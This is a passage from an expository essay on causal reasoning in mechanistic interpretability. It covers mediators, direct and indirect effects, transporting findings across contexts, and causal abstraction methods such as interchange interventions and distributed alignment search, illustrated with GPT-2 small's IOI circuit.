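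Weinberger finds a similar result for the indirect effect, using Hesslow's example of birth control pills and blood clots. Suppose two women are equally likely to become pregnant without the pill, but the pill is a more effective contraceptive for one of them. If they are otherwise alike, the indirect effect through the blood chemical is the same for both, because we evaluate it with the pill withheld. Similarly, when we patch one head's new activation into a network's run on the old input, the result doesn't depend on how the other heads would have responded to the new input. It does depend on their activations on the old input, which may change with the prompt.

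### Stability, breadth and guidance

*Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) defines stability as whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. An example in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) shows what intermediate steps can tell us about stability. Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws the rock, and the bottle shatters. The connection between the scratch and the shattering is very fragile, but the links within it are less so, because people usually keep their promises and rocks usually break bottles. Finding these links tells us what would break the connection, such as Billy not making the promise, though it doesn't make the connection any stronger.

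Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and a deeper explanation lets us answer more of them. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a certain height, but it fails on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also cover Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that a generalisation that is sensitive to background conditions has left out some variable on which the outcome depends.

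In our example, the missing variable is $c$. Changing $X$ from 0 to 1 raises $Y$ by 5 in one prompt, but it changes $Y$ by $1 + 2c$ in every prompt that leaves the rule for $Y$ and the mediator's default unchanged. Weinberger makes the same connection when he writes that direct and indirect effects let us answer a wider range of these what-if questions.

However, *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two ways a generalisation can become more stable. One is to have more *breadth*, which means holding in a wider range of circumstances. For example, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blockage in an artery of the lungs) by causing a blood clot. "Clots cause embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms", because smoking and birth control pills also cause clots.

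A generalisation has more *guidance* if it tells us more about the circumstances in which it holds. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" has more guidance than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", because it excludes people whose cholesterol is the harmless, high-density kind. It is no broader, since low-density cholesterol is responsible whenever high cholesterol causes heart disease.

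Woodward had argued that mechanisms are valuable because the link from the mediator to the outcome usually holds even where the original cause is absent. Blanchard and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation. When one neuron signals to another, it releases chemicals that cross a gap and attach to receptors on the other side. These chemicals hardly ever cross the gap unless a neuron has released them, so the later links apply in scarcely more situations than the whole chain does. Knowing the steps is still useful because it shows what would block the signal, such as a faulty channel in the first neuron or a drug that already occupies the receptors.

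Weinberger's claim depends more on guidance than on breadth. $M$ can affect $Y$ widely even if $X$ no longer moves $M$. The mechanism in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit supplied some guidance. It narrowed "GPT-2 small names the indirect object" to something closer to "GPT-2 small names the indirect object if only the other name is repeated". The second version covers fewer sentences, but it excludes the error-prone ones with an extra mention of Mary. The guidance was incomplete because it did not include a warning about "the keys".

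Breadth and guidance can also conflict. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and makes others worse, in a pattern too complicated to describe. A doctor who wants to avoid harm should restrict the claim to the first group. This leaves out patients in the second group whom the treatment would cure, so a doctor who cares most about the number of cures may prefer the broader claim.

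### Mediators that predict nothing

A sceptic could accept all this and still object that mediators are too easy to find. Let $M$ be all the activations in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, at every position in the text. The input affects the output only through $M$, so $M$ is a mediator for every task the model performs, and the direct effect is zero in every context. Weinberger's invariance result is then true but useless. The rule from $M$ to the output is also the same on every prompt, so it has as much breadth as anyone could want. But to tell whether the output will depend on the names in a new sentence, we have to work out $M$ for that sentence and then its effect on the output, which means running the network.

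A mediator that exactly copies the input would be just as unhelpful, because we would still need to know whether the output's dependence on the input will last.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, makes the related complaint that Woodward's theory of explanation risks recommending explanations at so high a level that they are "virtually vacuous". A whole layer has the opposite fault of being far too detailed, but in both cases the theory needs a further restriction on the choice of variables.

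Weinberger accepts part of the objection. He writes that a single mediator on a single path is not especially interesting, and his own examples have several paths. He also remarks that "part-whole relationships are cheap", in response to the philosopher Carl Craver, who holds that the components of a mechanism explain its behaviour in a special way, as parts at a lower level. Weinberger's proposal needs no special notion of a component, so researchers needn't settle whether an attention head is one before using it to make predictions. But as the example of the whole layer shows, a variable isn't useful just because it lies between input and output.

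The best reply is that a mediator helps when it divides a hard question into easier ones. Wages are easier to look up than the results of a job scheme that nobody has run. In the example with $M = cX$, a single number sums up everything the rest of the prompt does to the effect, while a whole layer provides no such simplification. A mediator in a network is useful only if we can describe how it responds to the input, or how the output responds to it, more simply than by running the model. Weinberger's claim therefore depends on finding such a variable, and his argument doesn't guarantee that one exists for every task.

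A mediator can also be too simple. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a rule that predicts a plant's height from the total amount of water it receives. The rule fails if someone pours all the water on the plant on the last day of the growing season, so they suggest replacing the total with the amount for each week. Similarly, if we summarize a head's output in one number, we may lump together activations that have different effects on later layers. The number would be easy to reason about, but we couldn't use it to predict the network's output.

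### Misplaced confidence in a chain

In *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation* (2021), DiMarco argues that information about intermediate causes can mislead us about how stable a cause is. Epidemiologists often know that one thing causes another without knowing the steps in between, which makes the explanation a "black box". Filling in the steps is supposed to make it more intelligible. DiMarco calls it "wishful intelligibility" when scientists misjudge the limitations of such an explanation, and she thinks this is sometimes a reason to prefer the black box.

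Checking the links in a chain separately can make a dependence seem more likely to last than it is. Suppose that a chain has three links, each of which holds in 90% of contexts, independently of the others. Each link looks reliable, but all three hold together in only 73% of contexts. Someone might also test the link from $M$ to $Y$ on hundreds of prompts, find that it always holds, and become confident about the effect of $X$ without checking whether $X$ still moves $M$. It is also possible to underestimate how long a dependence will last, because another path may take over when the mediator fails, as happens with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

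These are mistakes in using the information. We can avoid some of them by calculating the combined effect, as with $1 + 2c$, instead of judging the chain by how reliable its links seem. The black box has limits too, and we can't tell from it where they are. But DiMarco's objection still applies when we can't find out how the links behave in the new context. In that case, it may be better to measure the total effect in many contexts than to study the mediator closely in one.

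Weinberger discusses an example of this from the economist Guido Imbens. Studies in Tennessee, Connecticut and Israel all found that smaller classes improved educational outcomes, which seems to be evidence that they would do so in California too. Weinberger finds this intuition clear but says he doesn't know how to give a rigorous account of it.

He tentatively suggests that a mediator could provide similar evidence within a single population. Suppose that smaller classes have a large total effect on results, and an indirect effect of similar size through pupils' satisfaction. The indirect effect measures what satisfaction does while everything else stays as it was in large classes, and the total effect includes what satisfaction does once everything else has responded. If the two effects are close in size, he reasons, the path through satisfaction works in much the same way under both conditions.

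The test can give the wrong answer when a direct effect cancels an interaction. At $c = -1$ in the table above, the total and indirect effects are both $-1$, so the path through $M$ appears robust. But moving $M$ from 0 to $-1$ lowers $Y$ by 1 when $X$ is 0 and by 2 when $X$ is 1. The total and indirect effects match only because the direct effect of $+1$ cancels the interaction of $-1$. INT, the measure that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed, would reveal the problem.

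### When the mediator improves and the outcome gets worse

In a well-known medical case, reasoning from an intermediate variable led to deaths. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many of them are more likely to die. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. Between 1986 and 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on more than 1,700 patients in 27 centres. It randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took the placebo.

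One possible explanation is that the extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart and did little harm themselves. Doctors had good evidence that the drugs reduced the beats, but mostly correlational evidence that the beats caused death. If so, assuming that the beats caused death was the same mistake as assuming that a network uses an activation because a probe can read something from it.

The drugs also acted on the heart in other ways. Encainide, one of the drugs in the trial, often causes dangerous heart rhythms of its own. In Pearl's terms, this is a harmful direct effect, and it could have outweighed a benefit from suppressing the extra beats. So we can't tell from the rise in deaths whether suppressing the extra beats helped, did nothing or did harm.

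An outcome can even get worse through the mediator itself, if more of the mediator is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Weinberger imagines that the student who met the professor then drinks vodka and forgets some of her advice. Paper quality runs from 0 to 3, and the grade out of 10, for a student who has had the meeting, is

$$Y = 6 + (M - 1)^2$$

If the student remembers all the advice, quality is 3 and the grade is 10. If he forgets everything, quality is 0 and the grade is 7. But if he remembers a little, quality is 1 and the grade is only 6, perhaps because slightly clearer writing makes his confusion more obvious. Weakening the link from the meeting to the paper therefore lowers the grade by four points, while cutting it completely lowers the grade by three. For the same reason, the damage measured when an experiment removes a head's contribution entirely isn't an upper limit on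 the damage from a context that only weakens that contribution.

CAST does not refute Weinberger's argument, because step 4 requires knowing how death depends on the drug and the extra beats together, and the doctors did not know this. It does show how easily people can think they know enough when they don't. The doctors also could not measure the drug's direct effect. We can measure direct effects in a network, but we would have to do so again in a new context unless we had reason to think that the mediator's default value and the rule for the output were still the same.

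## Carrying a finding from one context to another

Anyone who reuses an old measurement in a new context assumes that the two contexts have something in common. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) object that scientists rarely state this assumption. Scientists tend instead to list "threats", things that could go wrong if someone applied the results elsewhere, because citing a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim work out which assumptions would justify carrying a result over, which they call *transport*, and how to adjust the result in each case.

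### Reweighting by the new mix of cases

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and we want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, we can average the Los Angeles results using New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $z$ is the age group, $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets $X$ to $x$, and the asterisk stands for New York.

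The calculation for prompts is the same. Suppose changing an input variable raises the probability of some output by 0.9 on short prompts and by 0.3 on long ones. If 80% of the prompts in the original experiment were short, the average effect was $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. If only 25% of the prompts in the new context are short, the average will be $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45$. We can work this out by counting long prompts, without repeating the experiment, but someone who knew only the 0.78 would greatly overestimate the effect.

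Pearl and Bareinboim show their assumptions in a *selection diagram*, an ordinary causal diagram with extra square nodes called selection nodes. A selection node pointing at a variable means that the two contexts may differ in the rule that sets the variable, or in the causes of it that the diagram leaves out. In the example, a selection node points at prompt length but none points at the output. Leaving out the second node represents the assumption that prompts of the same length respond alike in both contexts. If every variable had a selection node, we would have no reason to carry anything over. A selection node pointing at $X$ doesn't prevent us from carrying the finding over, since the experimenter sets $X$ anyway.

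We can't choose the right adjustment from the statistics alone. Suppose the researcher had recorded the number of commas in each prompt instead of its length, and that commas themselves make no difference. If the new prompts have more commas because they are longer, the effect will be smaller than 0.78, but if their writers just use commas more often, it will still be 0.78. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a stand-in for age. We can find out which explanation is right by adding commas to a prompt, or lengthening it, and measuring the effect again, whereas nobody can change a New Yorker's age.

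An average also depends on which prompts it covers. Weinberger notes in his dissertation that a causal diagram doesn't settle whether a drug trial in Madison is about the city, all of Wisconsin or the whole Midwest. The 0.7% error rate that Wang and colleagues found on IOI is likewise an average over the templates and names they chose, and no natural population of prompts has that mix.

Several experiments can help even if none has the same mix of prompts as the new context. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, complains that the usual way of pooling studies amounts to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes taking from each study only what it shares with the new context. For example, we might take the effect on short prompts from one dataset and the effect on long prompts from another.

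### Measuring the mediator again

In the example above, changing $X$ did not change the length of the prompt. A mediator does respond to $X$, so we need to know how often it takes each value for each setting of $X$:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\, P^*(m \mid do(x))$$

The first factor comes from the old experiments. The second is the mediator's response, which we measure afresh in the new context.

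Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a drug that acts on a disease partly through a biomarker such as cholesterol. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies start selling other products that lower it. The drug may then affect cholesterol differently than it did in the trial. If heart disease still depends on the drug and cholesterol in the same way, researchers only need to find out how the drug now affects cholesterol. Sometimes they can do this by observation. If another factor influences both drug use and cholesterol, researchers may need a second experiment, but measuring cholesterol takes less time than tracking heart attacks.

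Here is an invented example for a network. The mediator $M$ is either on or off, and the table gives the probability of a certain output:

| | $M$ off | $M$ on |
|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $X = 1$ | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In the old context, $M$ is on in 10% of prompts when $X$ is 0 and in 90% when $X$ is 1. The output has a probability of 0.14 when $X$ is 0 and 0.84 when $X$ is 1, so the effect of $X$ is 0.70. In the new context, $M$ is on in only 50% of prompts when $X$ is 1, and nothing else has changed. The probability of the output when $X$ is 1 falls to 0.60, which reduces the effect to 0.46.

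Treating $M$ like prompt length would give the wrong answer, because $X$ turns $M$ on. If $X$ is 1 in half of the new prompts, $M$ is on in 30% of them overall, and using 30% for both values of $X$ would give an effect of 0.26.

The table can also mislead us if some other feature of the prompts affects both $M$ and the output. Suppose $M$ is usually off in long prompts, and long prompts also make the output less likely for reasons unrelated to $M$. Then most of the old prompts with $M$ off were long, which partly explains the low figures in that column. If the new prompts are short and $M$ is off for a different reason, those figures will be too low. We would need separate tables for short and long prompts. This problem is serious for language models because almost any feature of a prompt may affect many activations at once.

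### Contexts that differ in only part of a rule

A selection node pointing at the mediator means that both the mediator's default value and its response to $X$ may differ between the contexts. But as the previous section explained, only the default value and the rule for the outcome need to stay the same for the direct effect to stay the same. Weinberger therefore argues that effects along single paths can be invariant under conditions that selection diagrams cannot express. He adds a second kind of node, the D-node, to show that two populations share a default value even though the mediator may differ in other ways.

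Weinberger's addition matters most when we can't measure the mediator's response in the new population. We could then carry over the direct effect even though we couldn't determine the total effect. In a network we usually can measure the response, so the addition makes less practical difference.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, later refined the diagrams so that they could show a difference in only one part of the rule that determines the outcome. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that makes some people play Russian roulette. In the trial, 17.5% of those who play die, while 1% of those who don't play die of other causes. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. They ask what percentage would die if everyone in New York had to play.

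With a selection node pointing at death, we can't say. But the cities differ in people's health and presumably not in their revolvers. So Cinelli and Pearl split the rule in two: a person dies if either ill health or the bullet kills them. Assuming that these happen independently, we can recover the chance that the game kills someone who would otherwise have lived, and apply it to the New Yorkers who would otherwise have lived:

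$$\frac{0.175 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad 0.05 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.208$$

The answer is 20.8%, assuming the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died. That assumption is obviously true for Russian roulette but not for most treatments. Without it, the data only narrow the answer to between 16.8% and 20.8%.

The refined diagram has separate nodes for a person's fate without the game and their fate with it. We could probably express Weinberger's condition the same way, by drawing separate nodes for the mediator's value without the cause and its value with the cause, and attaching the selection node only to the value with the cause.

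Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A for children. They used a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, and the survival rate of untreated children in West Java to predict that 96.7% of treated children there would survive. The actual figure was 96.8%. However, 95.4% survived without treatment, and the 95% interval for the prediction ran from 95.6% to 97.5%, so the prediction was compatible with almost no benefit. Cinelli and Pearl warn that the method would fail in places where many children die of causes that vitamin A doesn't affect.

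The same reasoning probably doesn't carry over to GPT-2 small. An extra mention of Mary raised its error rate on IOI from 0.7% to 23.4%. Suppose that some unrelated difficulty in a new set of sentences raised the ordinary error rate to 10%. If the extra mention still caused errors in the same share of the sentences that the model would otherwise get right, the error rate with both would be about 31%. But both causes of error change the scores for the same two names, so they probably don't act independently. The unrelated difficulty may leave the model only just correct on many sentences, and the extra mention would then cause errors in a larger share of them. To use this method, we have to know how the parts of a mechanism combine as well as what they are.

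### What can change when the weights are fixed

Joshi and colleagues adopt a distinction between contexts where only the inputs vary and contexts where the mechanism itself varies. A drug may work differently in New York because New Yorkers' bodies work differently, which is a difference in mechanism. A new prompt changes only a network's input, since the weights stay fixed.

A diagram with every activation in GPT-2 small would therefore need only one selection node, pointing at the prompt. We could carry over every rule in it, but using the diagram would mean running the network. In a diagram with only $X$, $M$ and $Y$, all the other activations are omitted causes. They change with the prompt, so $M$ and $Y$ may both need selection nodes even though no weight has changed.

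This narrows down what can have gone wrong when a prediction about new prompts fails. Leaving aside chance and mistakes in measurement, there are three possibilities:

- **An omitted variable.** The researcher left out something that matters, as the IOI circuit left out the object that John gives away.
- **An interaction.** The researcher included the right variables but assumed that the effect of one didn't depend on the others.
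- **An untested value.** Some activation took a value outside the range in the original experiments. For example, suppose that $Y$ is 0 whenever $M$ is below 5 and $M - 5$ otherwise. If $M$ never exceeded 4 in the experiments, it seemed to have no effect at all. A new prompt that raises it to 8 changes $Y$ to 3.

These overlap, since an omitted variable often changes an effect by interacting with $X$. But all three are faults in the researcher's description of the network, and we can look for them by rerunning the failed prompts, changing one thing at a time. By contrast, someone who applies a Tennessee class-size study to California has no guarantee that the underlying rules are the same.

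Only retraining or editing changes the rules themselves. Joshi and colleagues attribute failures of editing to unexamined assumptions about transport. They say it is an open question whether the theory can be used to predict which prompts an edit will affect.

### The extrapolator's circle

Pearl and Bareinboim admit that their method for transporting a finding requires us to know already where the two contexts might differ. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. To infer what happens in a new population from what happened in an old one, we must know that the two are similar enough. But if finding that out requires us to study the effect in the new population, we no longer need the inference.

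"Simple induction" assumes that the new population is like the old one unless we have reason to think otherwise. Steel rejects this solution because we often extrapolate in cases where we expect differences. Weinberger replies that whether it works depends on what we carry over. Suppose that 15% of Americans feel sick when they eat coriander leaves because of a certain gene, and that nobody in Japan has the gene. The average effect in America would be a bad guide to Japan, but the separate effects on people with and without the gene would both be good guides.

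Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. We work out the whole chain from cause to effect in the old population, then compare the new population with it only at the stages where we expect a difference. Sometimes we can check several stages at once by comparing a later stage, because a difference at an early stage should show up there too.

Suppose a new set of IOI sentences contains unusual names, and we suspect that the model will fail to detect when one of them occurs twice. We could record the output of the S-Inhibition heads, which depends on the heads that detect the repetition. If this output looked the same as on ordinary sentences, we might conclude that the earlier heads had worked as usual.

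However, this inference is only safe if nothing bypasses the stage we are checking. In GPT-2, information can bypass any head, and two differences may also cancel before they reach that stage. A normal output from the S-Inhibition heads would be good evidence that they had received what they needed, but weaker evidence that it came from the usual heads.

Weinberger's main criticism is that comparative process tracing still relies on simple induction for every stage we don't inspect. He also cites Howick and colleagues' objection that we need data from the new population just to decide which stages to inspect. Steel can fairly reply that inspecting one stage is still less work than inspecting them all. In biology, where a stage may take years to study, this could save a lot of time.

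Using a network's intermediate variables to predict its output on a single prompt saves almost no time. By the time we have recorded the S-Inhibition heads, the model has done more than half of its computation, and it finishes the rest in a fraction of a second.

### What is left to predict

If we can run the network to see what it does on a given input, predictions are only worth making about whole classes of input that nobody has tested, such as the questions users will ask next year.

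Sampling is a strong alternative to theory for predicting a model's accuracy on a new class of prompts. If we can draw 500 typical prompts from the class and mark the model's answers, we will usually get its accuracy to within about four percentage points, without knowing anything about mediators. A study of the mechanism therefore has to offer something that such a sample doesn't.

Knowing the mechanism might help when failures are rare. A sample of 500 prompts will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000, but someone who knows the mechanism can write sentences that should make it fail, like those with the extra mention of Mary. Knowing the mechanism may also help when we can't draw a typical sample, because the new prompts don't exist yet or someone will write them to make the model fail.

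The third case is when we can run the model but can't easily tell whether its answers are right. Let $Y$ in the transport formula indicate whether an answer is correct. We learn how correctness depends on $X$ and $M$ from old prompts whose answers somebody has marked. For the new prompts we need only $X$ and $M$, which we can record without knowing the right answers. Marking takes the most work when we study a new context of this kind, and a mediator might let us avoid it.

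But fixed weights give us less protection here, because whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. If we ask who the prime minister is, the model may go through exactly the same steps before and after an election but be right only before it, because the rule for $Y$ has changed.

### Claims and the evidence for them

Much published work on networks doesn't state how far its findings should extend. Joshi and colleagues think its causal claims often exceed the evidence. Following Pearl, they sort claims into three levels, which they illustrate with a model's refusals. The first level is association, where certain activations accompany refusals. The second is intervention, where changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third is counterfactual, where a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Evidence at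 one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence, though the underlying findings may still be correct. The annotators judged the strength of a claim largely by its verbs, so a paper that reported a patching experiment and wrote that a component "encodes" something could count as making a counterfactual claim. Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers may use such words by convention.

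They also write that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This is a reasonable view of patients but seems too strong for networks. One of their examples is the claim that a set of components $S$ was necessary for the output on a prompt $x_0$, which they write as

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The left side is the output with those components set to zero, and the right side is the ordinary output. We can compute both by running the network twice, using the same random numbers each time if it samples its words at random. Joshi and colleagues say that such a claim needs a model specifying what stays fixed, but the network's own equations already specify this.

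Their doubt is more convincing when the claim is about a concept, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised that the request was harmful. To test this, we have to decide which activations represent that recognition and what values they would have had. Two researchers might choose differently and get different answers. Running the network again gives the exact result of each choice, but doesn't show which choice matches the claim. Even if we are certain of a counterfactual about one prompt, it doesn't establish anything about another prompt.

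Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of IOI, state the assumptions that their causal claims need. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. For example, a large patching effect shows that the patch changed the model's output, but it may have done so through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

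Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers again found no dedicated section. But the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which wouldn't normally show whether a paper has one, and they agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point, despite its size.

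They propose that authors list their assumptions and test at least one. For activation patching, the list would state that the circuit includes every route by which the input affects the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate routes that are normally dormant, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest. This would make the papers easier to criticise. But all three assumptions could be true on one set of templates, and we still wouldn't know what happens on other prompts. To predict that, authors would also have to state which features of a prompt they expect to change the effect, and over what range of activations they have tested it.

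## High-level causal models and the inputs on which they hold

A description of a network has to be precise enough to test before anyone can say on which inputs it holds. Wang and colleagues explained the IOI circuit mostly in words, so two readers could disagree about whether a new result fits the explanation. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues developed, replaces the words with a second causal model. This *high-level causal model* has a few named variables and a rule for each. To test it, we change one of its variables, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the model and the network give the same output.

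### Matching interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychological studies of abstract thought in children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, which match if each pair contains two identical objects or each contains two different ones. For example, square-square matches circle-circle, and square-circle matches star-moon, but square-square does not match star-moon.

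An obvious way to solve the task has two intermediate variables:

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The square brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small hand-built network that works this way. If each input $x_1, \dots, x_4$ is 0 or 1, its first layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

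If the first two inputs are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The later layers output 0 if the pairs match and a positive number if they don't. To translate from the network to the high-level model, we set $B_1$ to 1 if $h_1 = h_2$, $B_2$ to 1 if $h_3 = h_4$, and $C$ to 1 if the output is 0.

We can test $B_1$ by patching. We use (0, 0, 0, 1) as the *base* input, on which the pairs don't match, and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the *source* input. In the high-level model, $B_1$ is 1 for the base and 0 for the source. Replacing the base's $B_1$ with the source's makes both $B_1$ and $B_2$ 0, so the model predicts that the output changes to "match". In the network, the base's activations are (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source's are (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying the first two from the source gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and the network does output 0, which means "match".

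To state the requirement in general, let $L$ be the network, $H$ the high-level model, and $\tau$ the mapping from the network's values to those of $H$. For each intervention $i$ on the network, let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on $H$. Then $H$ is an exact abstraction of $L$ if

$$\tau\big(L_i(b)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(b)\big)$$

for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$ in the chosen sets. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the model. The equation covers only the inputs and interventions that somebody has chosen.

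Weinberger's argument requires a mediator like $B_1$. We can describe how $B_1$ responds to the input, and how the output responds to $B_1$, without running the network.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the share that they pass. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable $X$ and a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$,

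$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[L_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $L_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when the activations assigned to $X$ are set to the values they took on the source. $H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on the base when $X$ is set to its value on the source. The term in the sum is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

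We have to compare the score with that of a patch that has no effect. Suppose that $B_1$ is 1 for half of the inputs. The base and the source then have the same value of $B_1$ in half of the random pairs, and the high-level model predicts no change in the output for those pairs. If the network solves the task, a patch with no effect will therefore score 50%.

A causal model can score perfectly at a layer where the network hasn't yet computed the model's intermediate variable. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested a model whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum. It scored 100% at every layer, including early layers where the three numbers were still separate. Patching enough activations transfers everything about the source input that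 matters to the answer, whether or not the network has added the numbers yet. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it leaves the network a black box. It has the same fault as a mediator that consists of a whole layer.

### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network, two activations encode only $B_1$. Training seldom produces such a clear separation. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the matching task, researchers found no group of individual activations that behaved like the variables in the high-level model. The researchers did find the variables after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same state with a different set of axes.

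For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the variable we want is their sum. The base has activations (3, 1) and the source has (0, 2), so the sums are 4 and 2. To replace the base's sum with the source's and keep the base's difference, we change the base to (2, 0). Its sum is now 2 and its difference is still 2, although neither activation has the value it had in the source.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to exchange:

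1. Choose a high-level variable, a place in the network, and the number of directions, $k$, that may carry the variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary set of $k$ directions at right angles to each other, written as the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Draw a base and a source, run the network on both, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Replace the base's activations with $h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b)$. This moves them to the source's position along the chosen directions and leaves them unchanged along all others. Let the network finish its computation.
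5. Work out which output the high-level model gives after the same exchange, and adjust $R$ slightly so that the network gives this output a higher probability.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed. But step 5 uses the high-level model's answers, so DAS searches for the directions that make that model seem as accurate as possible. Huang and colleagues used DAS to find variables for predicting whether a language model's answers would be correct.

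### A model that credits the wrong input

A high-level model can pass every test on one set of inputs and still be wrong about what causes the output. The LessWrong forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a tiny example. It is apparently by Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, a doctoral student at the Copenhagen Causality Lab.

The system has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A middle variable copies $X_1$, and the output copies the middle variable, so $X_2$ doesn't affect the output. We test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal. The high-level model is a chain of three variables, each copying the one before. We correctly assign its second variable to the middle variable and its third to the output, but we assign its first to $X_2$ instead of $X_1$.

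| Input ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Intervention | $X_2$, middle, output in the system | The same in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | set middle to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set middle to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The high-level model is right in the first four rows and wrong in the last. Jørgensen argues that even if it is a good model of the system on (0, 0) and (1, 1), we study mechanisms partly to predict what would happen on other inputs, and anyone who believed that $X_2$ controlled the output would get those wrong.

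Ordinary IOI sentences contain a similar coincidence. The name that occurs twice is always the giver's, so a model in which GPT-2 small avoids the giver's name fits these sentences as well as one in which it avoids the repeated name. The two models predict different behaviour when a sentence mentions Mary a second time, as in the sentences that Wang and colleagues wrote to make GPT-2 small fail.

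A commenter on the post generalised the problem. Suppose that a high-level model is a valid abstraction of a system $M$ on $n$ inputs. We can always define a second system, $M^+$, that differs from $M$ only on one further input:

$$M^+(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is one of the first } n \text{ inputs} \\ M(x) + 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is input } n+1 \end{cases}$$

The high-level model fits both $M$ and $M^+$ equally well on the first $n$ inputs. If it also gives the right answer for $M$ on the next input, it gives the wrong one for $M^+$. We cannot determine which system we have by testing it on the first $n$ inputs, however large $n$ is.

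Jørgensen agrees and finds this unsurprising. We need assumptions to rule out systems like $M^+$, and he thinks researchers should work out what those assumptions are. The construction also counts against every other finite set of tests, including tests of outputs alone, so it is no reason to abandon mediators in particular. He objects instead that the high-level model misdescribes the system even on the inputs where all its predictions are right.

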